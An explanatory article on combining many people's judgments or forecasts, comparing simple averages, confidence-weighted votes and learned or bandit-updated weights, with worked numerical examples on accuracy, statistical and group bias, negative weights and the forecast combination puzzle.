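# Weighting People's Judgments or Simply Averaging Them: When Learned Weights Improve Accuracy and Reduce Bias

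## What are the ways to combine many people's judgments?

Judgment aggregation means turning several people's answers to the same question into one answer. Juries do this with verdicts, economic panels with forecasts, hospitals with the readings of several radiologists, and some online platforms with users' opinions on whether a news story is true. The simplest method gives everyone's answer equal weight. Another gives some people's answers more weight than others'. Nobody knows beforehand whose answers deserve more weight, but a program can learn the weights by comparing past answers with what turned out to be true. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for decades over when this is worth the extra work. A newer question is whether learned weights also make a group's errors depend less on whether a case concerns, for example, a man or a woman.

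Researchers in this field use "expert" to mean any person or computer program whose judgment enters the combination, whether the person is a physician or a layperson. An expert's advice is the number given for each option, such as the probability that a headline is real.

The idea that a group can be more accurate than its members goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. The theorem applies to a yes-or-no vote in which every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time in a group of five and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. The theorem's weak point is its assumption of independence.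 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other still see the same evidence and share the same habits of thought, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The standard example of combining numerical guesses involves the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recounts how the statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses at an English agricultural fair. The median guess, the middle one when ranked by size, was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Retellings often credit the average instead, as *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) does, but the mechanism it describes is the same. When individual errors are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

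### One headline, five ratings

In an invented example, a platform asks five people how likely a headline is to be real. It labels the headline real if their combined answer is above one half, and altered otherwise. The platform has also worked out a set of weights from how often each person was right about the last twenty headlines.

| Expert | Probability that the headline is real | Vote | Right on last 20 | Learned weight |
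|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.98 | real | 15 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 0.55 | real | 12 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0.55 | real | 12 | 0.15 |
| Dev | 0.20 | altered | 16 | 0.35 |
| Eva | 0.10 | altered | 10 | 0 |

In a majority vote, each person's vote counts equally, and the headline passes as real by three to two. Ben's and Carla's votes count in full, although both are nearly undecided. This method is crude, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on joint decisions by people and machines, cites earlier research in which majority voting did well across many settings and weighted rules had trouble beating it consistently.

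The simple average gives every expert equal weight by adding the five ratings and dividing by five. The result is 0.476, which changes the label to "altered". Averaging takes some account of confidence, since each rating moves the result in proportion to its distance from one half. Ana's rating is 0.48 above one half and Ben's and Carla's are each 0.05 above, while Dev's and Eva's are a combined 0.70 below.

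An average also requires numerical answers. As Dietrich and List note, answers such as "likely" and "unlikely" can be ordered but not averaged. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) faced this in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, in an experiment much like the platform's problem. They showed 200 people genuine headlines and headlines in which they had swapped the social group, for instance "men" for "women". Participants chose among five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the researchers coded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The median requires only that answers can be ordered. In the platform's case it is 0.55, and with an odd number of experts it is never on the opposite side of one half from the majority. It also resists outliers, so a few guesses of a million pounds would not have changed Galton's figure.

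A confidence-weighted vote rewards certainty more than the average does. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) weight each expert's vote by ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), the logarithm of the odds, where *c* is the probability the expert gives of being right. Ana, who is 98 per cent sure, has a weight of 3.89, while Ben and Carla have 0.20 each. Dev and Eva, who are 80 and 90 per cent sure that the headline is altered, have weights of 1.39 and 2.20. The "real" side wins by about 0.7, which converts to a 67 per cent probability that the headline is real.

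This rule is the best possible one if the experts judge independently and their stated confidence is accurate. It is also sensitive to the exact confidence each expert states. If Ana had written 0.90 instead of 0.98, the simple average would have fallen only from 0.476 to 0.46, but the confidence-weighted result would have fallen from 67 per cent to 27 per cent, reversing the label. An expert who states 100 per cent certainty gets infinite weight.

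How well confidence weighting works therefore depends largely on whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Meyen and colleagues tested the rule on seven groups of three students, who judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced a rapid sequence of coloured discs. People's confidence in that task is known to be accurate, and the confidence-weighted rule matched the accuracy of the groups' real discussions, while a simple majority vote was less accurate. By contrast, in the experiment by Abels and colleagues, participants' confidence in judging headlines was a poor guide to their accuracy, and a vote that gave stronger ratings more weight did consistently worse than the best person in the group.

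The platform could instead ignore people's opinions of themselves and follow the single expert with the best record. That expert is Dev, so the platform would treat the headline as altered, with a probability of only 0.20 of being real. This method discards everything Ana knows, even though Dev got only one more answer right out of twenty than she did.

Learned weights draw on people's records and discard only worthless advice. In the invented history, Ana and Dev are the most accurate and tend to err on different headlines, so each gets a weight of 0.35. Eva has done no better than a coin flip, so her weight is 0. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 0.578, so the headline is again judged real. A person's weight should depend on both accuracy and whose mistakes he or she shares.

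These are global weights, meaning that the same set applies to every headline. If Dev were very good at judging headlines about age but very bad at judging headlines about gender, the platform might use local weights instead, with a different set for each kind of headline.

### Deciding again and again

Adaptive aggregation, in which the weights change as outcomes become known, needs a series of decisions. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which the experts look at a case and give their advice, and the learner, here the platform's program, combines the advice and chooses an option. After the outcome, the learner updates how it combines advice and moves on to the next case. In this basic form, the program uses only the numbers the experts give, not the headline itself, so the method can be used for cases that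 people can understand but that would be hard to turn into data.

Exponential weights is a classic and simple rule for updating the weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a version in which, at a learning rate of one, a correct answer doubles an expert's weight. Suppose the platform starts with 0.2 for each expert and the headline proves real. Ana, Ben and Carla were right, so their weights double. After the program rescales the weights to add up to one, those three have 0.25 each, and Dev and Eva have 0.125 each. (In Hartline's version, each weight is the chance that the program follows that expert, so it picks one person's answer instead of blending them all.) A lower learning rate makes the weights steadier, but the program takes longer to pick out the good experts.

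That update was possible because the fact-check showed everyone who had been right. Such full feedback, where the learner finds out how every option would have turned out, is often unavailable. Suppose that each morning the platform has two candidate headlines and room for one, and that it checks only the one it runs. It then has bandit feedback, meaning that it learns the outcome of the option it chose and nothing about the other. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a player sees only what the chosen machine pays. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives medical treatment as a classic example, since a doctor sees how the patient fares on the prescribed drug but not how the patient would have fared on the alternative.

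Under bandit feedback, a learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses, so always choosing what looks best so far can leave it with a worse option permanently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example. One option always yields 0.5. Another yields 1 three times out of four and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.75. A learner tries each once and from then on chooses whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, its single trial of the better option yields 0. The learner then never tries that option again and loses an average of 0.25 in every later round. With full feedback, it would keep seeing the rewards of the option it didn't choose and would soon switch to it.

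The platform runs the same risk with people. If it starts out trusting Dev and always runs the headline he prefers, it checks only headlines that Dev liked. Ana may be good at recognising genuine stories that Dev dismisses, but the platform will never record the outcomes that would reveal this. The program therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn about it. Exploring hurts results whenever the option really is worse, and much of the theory of bandit algorithms concerns how to explore no more than necessary.

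### Better than whom?

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the reward it has lost compared with some benchmark. Hartline's benchmark is the best fixed choice in hindsight, meaning the option that would have given the highest total reward if chosen every time. Regret is then that option's average reward per round minus the learner's. When the options are experts, the benchmark is the best single expert.

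Suppose the five raters do exactly as well on the next twenty headlines as on the last twenty, the simple average gets 14 right, and the learned weights get 15. Dev, the best rater, gets 16, so the learned weights have a regret of one headline in twenty, or 0.05 per round. They still beat the simple average and the average member, who gets 13, but they get five fewer right than perfect decisions would. A report that gives only one of these comparisons can make the same performance look like a success or a failure.

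Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues point out that regret against the best expert equals regret against perfection only when one of the experts is perfect. If all the experts are mediocre, a program can have no regret against the best one and still decide badly. Its regret can also be negative, which means the combination did better than the best expert. A method that settles on following one person cannot achieve that. EXP4, a well-known bandit algorithm, has this limit because it shifts its weight towards the best single expert. Meta-CMAB was designed to overcome the limit by looking for the best blend of everyone's advice.

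The best expert in hindsight is a demanding benchmark because nobody knows at the start who it will be. Always following the expert with the best record so far can do much worse. Hartline describes a sequence in which two options alternate in giving a reward, timed so that the one with the better record always fails next. A learner that follows the leader earns nothing, while sticking with either option would have earned a reward about half the time.

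Beating the average member is much easier. Under a common measure of error, squared distance from the truth, the simple average's error equals the members' mean error minus the variance of their ratings. So whenever members disagree, the simple average always has a smaller error than a randomly picked member would have on average. *Aggregating for accuracy*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, adds that if the quantity could take any value, every other way of combining the estimates does worse than picking a member at random for some possible true value.

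If the headline is real, the members' squared errors average 0.371, while the simple average has a squared error of 0.275. Ana's is only 0.0004, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the simple average will beat any particular member. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the label. The simple average gives a 0.476 probability that the headline is real, so it wrongly labels it altered, while a member picked at random would have a three-in-five chance of labeling it correctly.

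Measured results can vary just as widely with the benchmark. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) paired relatively weak language models, programs that generate text and can also produce forecasts, and combined each pair's predictions. The simple mean was more accurate than both members in 65.66 per cent of pairs. It matched or beat a stronger benchmark, drawn from the wider group of models, in only 6.24 per cent. Learned linear weights raised these figures to 95.72 and 28.10 per cent, but most pairs still fell short of the stronger benchmark. Results were similar for the human raters in the headline experiment, where every combination method that Abels and colleagues tried tended to beat most members of a group, but several regularly lost to the best member.

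### Two things called bias

People want combined judgments to be unbiased as well as accurate, but "bias" is ambiguous. In statistics, it means systematic error, which *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) defines as the expected difference between an estimate and the truth. In discussions of discrimination, it usually means a difference between groups. For example, an international standard quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some people or groups compared with others.

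A lean and a group bias can each occur without the other. For example, Ben and Carla rate headlines about men and headlines about women, and exactly half of each group are real. Ben's ratings average 0.60 for both groups. He is too credulous by 0.10 whichever group the headline is about, so he has a lean but no group bias. Carla's ratings average 0.60 for headlines about women and 0.40 for headlines about men. Her overall average is 0.50, so she has no overall lean, but she rates claims about women 0.20 higher than claims about men. Someone whose ratings are right on average for both groups can also have a group bias, if the ratings are much more scattered for one of them.

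Such a difference may or may not be unfair. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses "bias" for the measurable deviation and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgment about it, because some deviations harm nobody and designers sometimes introduce one on purpose to offset another.

The two also call for different remedies. Subtracting 0.10 from all of Ben's ratings corrects his lean. Averaging his ratings with those of four equally credulous people does not, because any weighted average of ratings that are all 0.10 too high is also 0.10 too high. Subtracting the same number from all of Carla's ratings shifts both of her averages equally and leaves the gap of 0.20 between them, so the platform has to treat her advice on headlines about women differently from her advice on headlines about men, or else rely on her less.

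## When is a simple average already the best combination?

The simple average has the smallest squared error of any weighted average when every expert's errors overlap to the same degree with those of the group as a whole. This condition holds when experts are equally accurate and equally prone to share one another's mistakes, but it can also hold when they differ in skill. Otherwise, unequal weights do better, sometimes by a lot. Finding the best weights requires knowing how large everyone's errors are and how closely they coincide. In practice, a program can only estimate this from past cases, which reduces accuracy, but calculating the weights from the true values shows the most that any weights could achieve.

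### How errors combine

An expert's error on a case is the advice minus the truth. The average of its square over many cases is the expert's squared error. For a pair of experts, the matching figure is the average product of their errors on the same cases, or covariance. On the headline that five people rated earlier, Ben's error was −0.45 and Dev's was −0.80, so the product is 0.36. Errors in opposite directions give a negative product. Covariance is therefore large when two people tend to miss on the same side. (The textbook definition first subtracts each person's average error. Abels and colleagues, in their analysis of Meta-CMAB, leave it in, so a lean that two experts have in common also counts.)

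These figures fit in a square table *C*, with a row and a column for each expert, squared errors on the diagonal and covariances everywhere else. If the weights *w* add up to one, the error of a weighted average is the weighted average of the errors. Squaring it gives

squared error = Σₙ Σₘ *w*ₙ *w*ₘ *C*ₙₘ

The formula multiplies each cell of the table by the weights of its two experts and adds up the results. For two experts with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, squared errors *a*₁ and *a*₂, and covariance *c*, the sum is *w*₁²*a*₁ + *w*₂²*a*₂ + 2*w*₁*w*₂*c*.

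The weights that make this sum as small as possible are

*w* = *C*⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**1**)

where *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of the table and **1** is a column of ones. An expert's weight is thus the total of his or her row in the inverse, divided by the total of all its cells. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the result for pairs of forecasts and Newbold and Granger (1974) with the extension to larger groups. Physicists use the same formula to combine measurements, and Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, traces it to the 1930s. The usual derivation, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out, assumes that forecasts have no lean and that squared error is what matters. If overestimates cost more than underestimates, for example, other weights may be better.

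When the weights are the best possible, every expert's error has the same covariance with the error of the combination. If Ana's covariance were lower than Ben's, moving a little weight from Ben to Ana would reduce the combined error. Under equal weights, an expert's covariance with the combined error is the total of that expert's row in *C*, divided by the number of experts. The simple average is therefore optimal exactly when all the rows of *C* have the same total. Elliott and Liao (2025) use this condition in *Combining Forecasts* to show how many different groups of experts qualify.

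### Equally good experts

The plainest case is a group in which everyone has the same squared error *a* and every pair has the same covariance *c*. All the rows then match, so equal weights are best. With *N* experts, the table has *N* cells containing *a* and *N*(*N* − 1) cells containing *c*, and equal weights multiply each cell by 1/*N*². The total is

squared error = (*a* − *c*)/*N* + *c*

Suppose ten economists forecast inflation, each with a squared error of 0.25, or a typical miss of half a percentage point, and the errors of any two have a covariance of 0.05. The squared error of their simple average is 0.20/10 + 0.05, or 0.07. With 36 such economists it is about 0.056, and with a thousand it is 0.0502. As the group grows, the part of the error specific to each economist shrinks towards zero, but the 0.05 remains because the economists share that error and averaging can't cancel it.

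*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses the same limit by equating a set of dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. Averaging just five independent economists, each with a squared error of 0.25, would reduce the squared error to 0.05. The ten economists in the example are worth about three and a half independent ones, and adding more would never make the group worth more than five.

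Real forecasters' errors overlap far more. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023. The covariance between forecasters' errors was 80 to 84 per cent of an individual's squared error for economic growth and 58 to 65 per cent for inflation, depending on how far ahead they forecast. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaging five people cut the squared error by about 34 per cent for inflation and 16 per cent for growth. Averaging fifteen raised those reductions only to about 39 and 18.5 per cent. By the headcount measure, an unlimited number of these growth forecasters would equal about one and a quarter independent ones.

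Formal tests rejected the assumption that the forecasters in the survey were interchangeable. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still gives the average result for randomly chosen groups of any size, whatever values the table contains, provided that *a* is the average squared error and *c* is the average covariance. The formula can therefore describe how much a typical group gains from more members even when equal weights are not best.

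Equal skill isn't necessary either. Suppose one economist has a squared error of 0.20 and two others have 0.25. The best economist's errors have a covariance of 0.07 with those of each of the other two, whose errors have a covariance of only 0.02 with each other. Each economist's squared error and two covariances add up to 0.34, so the simple average is optimal, with a squared error of 0.1133. Weighting the economists in inverse proportion to their squared errors gives the best one more weight but raises the combined squared error slightly, to 0.1138. The best economist's greater accuracy is exactly offset by greater overlap with the others. Abels and colleagues write that the simple average is optimal only if, among other things, experts have similar expertise and uniform correlation, but those conditions are stricter than necessary.

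### When some experts are better

Take two forecasters with independent errors, Fay with a squared error of 0.1 and Gus with 0.4. Their simple average has a squared error of (0.1 + 0.4)/4, or 0.125, so it would be better to ignore Gus altogether. With independent errors, the best weights are proportional to one divided by each person's squared error. That is 10 for Fay and 2.5 for Gus, or 0.8 and 0.2 once they add up to one. The squared error is then 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.4, or 0.08. Gus is four times worse than Fay by this measure and still improves on her forecasts, as long as he gets a small enough weight. (For two independent experts, the simple average beats the better one whenever the other's squared error is less than three times as large.)

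Uneven skill harms the simple average less in larger groups. Abels and colleagues consider independent experts whose squared errors are evenly spaced from the best expert's error up to 1. If the best expert's error is 0.1 and there are two experts, the simple average has a squared error of 0.275, nearly three times that of the better expert, while the best weights give 1/(10 + 1), or 0.091. With ten experts, the simple average has an error of 0.055 and the best weights 0.034, both lower than the best expert's. Under this spacing, the simple average becomes more accurate than the best expert once the group has six members.

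The preprint of that paper also gives a shortcut for how much the best weights improve on the best expert in this case: *a* − (*a* − 1)/(*N* × *H*), where *a* is the lowest squared error and *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The shortcut is wrong. For two experts and *a* = 0.1, it gives an improvement of 0.4, which is larger than the squared error itself. The true improvement is 0.1 − 0.091, or about 0.009, which matches the preprint's general formula for independent experts. Direct calculations still support the qualitative conclusion. At *a* = 0.1, the improvement rises from 0.009 with two experts to 0.066 with ten, and with two experts it also rises as the better one gets worse.

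Unequal weights can beat the simple average without being optimal. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that either of two conditions is sufficient for this when the experts are independent and unbiased. One is that the weights rank the experts correctly and no two experts' weights differ by a larger ratio than their optimal weights do. The other is that each expert's weight lies between the equal share and the optimal weight. The second condition allows some mistakes in the ranking. If the optimal weights for three people are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, then weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 put the second person ahead of the first and still do better than equal weights.

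The example of Fay and Gus shows why weights can be quite inaccurate and still beat the simple average. If Fay's weight is *w* and Gus has the rest, the squared error is 0.08 + 0.5(*w* − 0.8)². Giving Fay a weight of 0.65, halfway between equal weights and the optimum, achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. Overshooting to a weight of 1 loses some of that gain but is still better than the simple average. The weights do have to favor Fay, since lowering her weight to 0.4 raises the squared error from 0.125 with equal weights to 0.16.

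### What a negative weight does

Fay and Gus probably read the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the table, their squared errors stay at 0.1 and 0.4, and only the covariance changes.

| Covariance | Fay's best weight | Gus's best weight | Squared error with best weights | Squared error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.15 |
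| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.15 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.20 |
| 0.19 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.0325 | 0.22 |

Gus becomes less useful as the covariance rises to 0.10. At 0.10, his forecast amounts to Fay's plus unrelated noise, so his weight is zero. Above 0.10, his weight is negative and he becomes useful again. Lista's general rule for two sources puts this turning point where the correlation equals the smaller typical error divided by the larger one, which is one half here.

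Gus's weight is −0.25 because, with a covariance of 0.15, he tends to make Fay's mistakes in an exaggerated form, not because he is usually wrong about the direction in which inflation is heading. When Fay is 0.2 points too high, Gus is on average 0.3 points too high. So a forecast from Gus that is above Fay's is evidence that Fay's is also too high. The combination 1.25 × Fay − 0.25 × Gus equals Fay's forecast minus a quarter of the amount by which Gus's exceeds it. If Fay forecasts 3.0 per cent and Gus 3.4, the combined forecast is 2.9, which is lower than both.

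Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* why negative weights can help. A combination with only positive weights always lies between the forecasts, so it can't reach the truth when both are on the same side of it. A negative weight lets the combination move outside that range, by an amount based on the gap between the forecasts. If Gus's errors were always exactly one and a half times Fay's, subtracting twice the gap (his forecast minus hers) from Fay's forecast would recover the truth every time. But Gus's forecasts also contain noise of their own, so the best correction is much smaller.

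The correction can easily go wrong. Radchenko and colleagues found that when two forecasts are highly correlated and similar in accuracy, small changes in the assumed figures can drastically change the best weights. Even in the milder case of Fay and Gus, someone who believes the covariance is 0.19 when it is really 0.15 will choose weights of 1.75 and −0.75, which give a squared error of 0.1375, worse than using Fay alone. When the forecasts are probabilities, a combination with negative weights can also fall below zero or rise above one.

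Many forecasters therefore set negative weights to zero or forbid them from the start. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forbidding them gives the same weights as an unrestricted calculation with some of the squared errors and covariances reduced. For Fay and Gus at a covariance of 0.15, the ban gives Fay all the weight. The unrestricted formula would do the same if the covariance were reduced to 0.10 and Gus's squared error to 0.30. If the original figures are correct, the ban raises the squared error of the combination from 0.0875 to 0.10. If they are unreliable guesses, reducing them may well improve accuracy.

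### Two camps

People in the same camp often make similar errors. Economists from one school of thought, for example, may repeat one another's mistakes but share few with economists from another school. Abels and colleagues analyse such polarised groups, assuming that errors in different camps are unrelated. If the members within each camp are equally good, the best method is to take a simple average within each camp, then combine these averages with weights inversely proportional to their squared errors.

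Suppose all ten members of a group have a squared error of 0.25. Eight belong to one camp and two to the other, and the covariance between two members' errors is 0.15 within a camp and zero across camps. The large camp's average has a squared error of 0.10/8 + 0.15, or 0.1625, and the small camp's has 0.10/2 + 0.15, or 0.20. The best weights are about 0.55 for the large camp and 0.45 for the small one, which give a combined squared error of 0.090. Each member of the small camp then counts more than three times as much as a member of the large one, although all ten are equally accurate. A simple average of all ten people gives the large camp a weight of 0.8 and has a squared error of 0.112.

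If another 72 people of the same kind join the large camp, the squared error of the simple average rises from 0.112 to 0.144. The newcomers are as accurate as the existing members, but they leave little weight for the only two people whose mistakes are different. The squared error of the large camp's average can never fall below 0.15, so by the headcount measure the camp is worth fewer than two independent experts, yet a simple average gives it the weight of eighty. With the best weights, the newcomers reduce the error slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086.

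Knowing who belongs to which camp is almost enough to fix this. In the group of ten, giving each camp half the weight produces a squared error of 0.091, barely above the minimum. If the camps are equal in size, accuracy and cohesion, all the rows of the table match and the simple average is already optimal.

When camps also differ in accuracy, the better choice of members can depend on the size of the group. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the majority should be the most accurate type of forecaster in a small group, but the type whose members' errors overlap least in a large one. The formula for equally good experts shows why. Suppose one type has a squared error of 0.10 per person and a covariance of 0.08 between members' errors, while the other has 0.25 and 0.05. The average of three people has a squared error of 0.087 for the more accurate type and 0.117 for the other. With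 thirty people, the errors are 0.081 and 0.057. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* reaches a related conclusion, that the trade-off between diversity and accuracy is linear when choosing members for a large group.

Elliott and Liao looked for the cases in which the simple average does worst when forecasters are equally accurate and their correlations and best weights are never negative. The worst case is a few forecasters with unrelated errors plus many near-copies, where it is best to drop the copies and take a simple average of the rest. In a group of 200 in which four-fifths are near-copies, the simple average's squared error is almost 60 per cent above the minimum. If only a fifth are near-copies, the excess is about 4 per cent. When they drew the correlations at random for small groups, the excess was mostly below 5 per cent. These percentages include an unpredictable shock as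 large as the forecasters' own errors, which makes the differences between methods look smaller. Still, they suggest that even perfect weights often improve little on the simple average when forecasters are similar, and that estimated weights improve on it even less.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose an unforeseen oil shock adds the same error to every inflation forecast, on top of each forecaster's own error. If the average square of that common error is *s*, the shock adds *s* to every cell of the table. The double sum then rises by *s* times the square of the total weight. Because the weights add up to one, the increase is *s* however they are divided among the experts. So the shock doesn't change which weights are best, as Elliott and Liao point out.

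Lista uses this to simplify the calculation for two sources with positive weights. Lista subtracts the covariance from each squared error, weights the experts in inverse proportion to what remains, and adds the covariance back. With a covariance of 0.05, Fay has 0.05 left and Gus 0.35, which gives weights of 0.875 and 0.125. Their own errors combine to 0.044, and adding back 0.05 gives the 0.094 in the table. A negative weight can push the total below the covariance only because Fay and Gus make the common mistake to different degrees. If they made it equally, it would not affect the difference between their forecasts.

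Unforeseeable events explain only part of the overlap in professional forecasters' errors. Elliott and Liao used a simple statistical model of economic growth to separate the predictable part of each outcome from the shock. Even after this adjustment, the errors were positively correlated in every pair of forecasters they examined, and strongly correlated in most pairs. Some of the shared error therefore appears to come from shared information or methods. If that error affects all forecasters equally, weights that add up to one cannot remove it either.

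No weighting removes a lean that everyone shares, as in the example of Ben and four equally credulous raters. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* shows that a shared lean also doesn't change how much good weights improve on equal ones. Likewise, if everyone has the same group bias, such as rating claims about women 0.20 higher than matching claims about men, any global weights that add up to one preserve the full gap.

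When forecasters have unequal biases, weights can make the combined forecast better or worse than a simple average. Suppose Fay's forecasts have a variance of 0.1 but are half a point too high on average, while Gus's have a variance of 0.4 and no bias, and their random errors are unrelated. Weights based only on variance would be 0.8 for Fay and 0.2 for Gus. These give too much weight to Fay's consistent but biased forecasts, so the expected squared error is 0.24 (0.08 from variance and 0.16 from bias), compared with about 0.19 for the simple average (0.125 from variance and 0.0625 from bias).

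Removing an error that everyone shares equally requires changing the combined answer itself, for instance by subtracting a known bias. If errors persist from one period to the next, the correction can be updated each period. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes adding a fraction of the last combined error to the next combined forecast. If last quarter's forecast was 0.4 points too low and half of such an error usually carries over, the next forecast goes up by 0.2 points. In series with persistent errors, this correction often improved accuracy more than combining the forecasts had. It can't correct for a new shock, because past errors contain no information about it.

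## Why do estimated weights often lose to equal weights?

Estimated weights lose to equal weights when estimating them adds more error than perfect weights would have removed. Perfect weights often improve accuracy only slightly when forecasters are similar, and the record of past cases is usually short. "Optimal" weights calculated from such a record can therefore be less accurate than equal weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that *Forecast combinations* credits to Stock and Watson (2004).

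### From Bates and Granger to Smith and Wallis

In their 1969 paper on optimal weights, Bates and Granger already noticed that simple methods work well. According to Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, this led them to try weights that only partly followed their own theory.

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications. Nearly all found that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and in many of them the simple average was the most accurate method or close to it. In one competition, which covered 1,001 economic series, the organisers tried two ways of combining forecasts, and the simple average was more accurate. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and a later study using the same techniques found the same. Clemen left open why the simple average works so well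 and when other methods work better.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to random error in the estimated weights. Suppose the best weight for each of two forecasts is one half. A weight estimated from a limited record will almost never be exactly one half, and any other weight makes the combination less accurate on average. Smith and Wallis supported this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They described the effect as "not large", but it could still explain the puzzle because the differences in accuracy between the methods were also small.

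### The cost of estimating a weight

Suppose Hana and Ivo forecast inflation without bias and make independent errors. Hana's squared error is 1.0 and Ivo's is 1.2. Their simple average has a squared error of (1.0 + 1.2)/4, or 0.550. The best weights give Hana 54.5 per cent and Ivo 45.5 per cent, which reduces the squared error only to 0.545.

A program has to estimate Hana's weight from past cases, so the weight will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what this does to the combination by treating the weight itself as random. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, then

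squared error = minimum squared error + var(*w*) × var(*d*)

where var(*w*) is the variance of Hana's estimated weight and var(*d*) is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The difference matters because a wrong weight does no harm when the forecasters agree.

For Hana and Ivo, var(*d*) is 1.0 + 1.2, or 2.2. If the program estimates the weight by regression, the usual method, var(*w*) is about 0.545/(2.2 × *T*) after *T* past cases. Multiplying by 2.2 gives an added error of 0.545/*T*. Perfect weights would reduce the simple average's error by about 0.0045, so the program needs about 120 past cases to match the simple average. With that many cases, the estimate of Hana's weight is typically off by as much as her best weight differs from one half.

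Far fewer cases are enough for Fay and Gus, the earlier pair, if their errors are independent and their squared errors are 1 and 4.

| Method | Squared error, Hana and Ivo | Squared error, Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.550 | 1.250 |
| Weights estimated from 20 cases | 0.573 | 0.840 |
| Weights estimated from 40 cases | 0.559 | 0.820 |
| Weights estimated from 120 cases | 0.550 | 0.807 |
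| Weights estimated from 400 cases | 0.547 | 0.802 |
| Perfect weights | 0.545 | 0.800 |

The approximation gives two cases as enough for Fay and Gus, but it understates the added error when records are very short. If the errors are normally distributed, the exact formula for the added error has *T* − 2 in place of *T*. Estimated weights then start to beat the simple average at four cases for Fay and Gus, and match it at 122 cases for Hana and Ivo.

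With *N* experts, the program has to estimate *N* − 1 weights, since the last one follows from the rest. Elliott and Liao show that, under the best conditions for regression, estimation raises the squared error by a fraction of about (*N* − 1)/*T*, where *T* is the number of past cases. With ten experts and 40 past cases, the estimated weights have about 22.5 per cent more squared error than perfect weights would. The simple average is more accurate unless its squared error exceeds that of perfect weights by more than this.

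Few groups have that much to gain from weighting. In nearly all of Elliott and Liao's randomly drawn groups of seven equally accurate forecasters, estimating the weights from 100 past cases added more error than the best possible weights could have removed. The same was true in about 90 per cent of groups with 200 cases, which would take fifty years to collect from a quarterly survey.

These calculations also assume that the best weights stay the same. If one forecaster improves or another changes methods, a regression on the whole record gives weights that were right on average in the past but may be wrong now. The program can discard old cases, but that makes *T* smaller and the weights noisier.

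### How estimation can add bias

Two unbiased forecasts can produce a biased combination if the estimated weight depends on the same data as the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that the bias equals the covariance between the weight on one forecast and the amount by which that forecast exceeds the other.

Suppose that half the time one model's forecast is 0.5 points too high and a second model's is 0.5 points too low. The rest of the time, their errors are reversed. Each model is right on average, and so is their simple average. But if the program happens to give a weight of 0.7 to whichever forecast is higher, the combined forecast is always 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 points too high.

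This can happen when a researcher fits statistical models and their weights to the same data. It is less of a risk when the experts are people and the weights come from earlier, unrelated cases, because the bias disappears if weights and forecasts are independent. Adding a suitable constant to the combination also removes the bias. The extra variance remains in both cases, and Claeskens and colleagues conclude that a combination with estimated weights may be worse than the simple average or even than one of the original forecasts.

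### When outcomes are hard to predict

Estimation error matters more when everyone misses the outcome for the same unforeseeable reason. A shared oil shock doesn't change the best weights, but it makes their benefit small compared with the total error. If the shock adds 5 to every squared error and covariance, Hana and Ivo's simple average gives a squared error of 5.550 and the best weights give 5.545. The possible improvement over the simple average falls from about 0.8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

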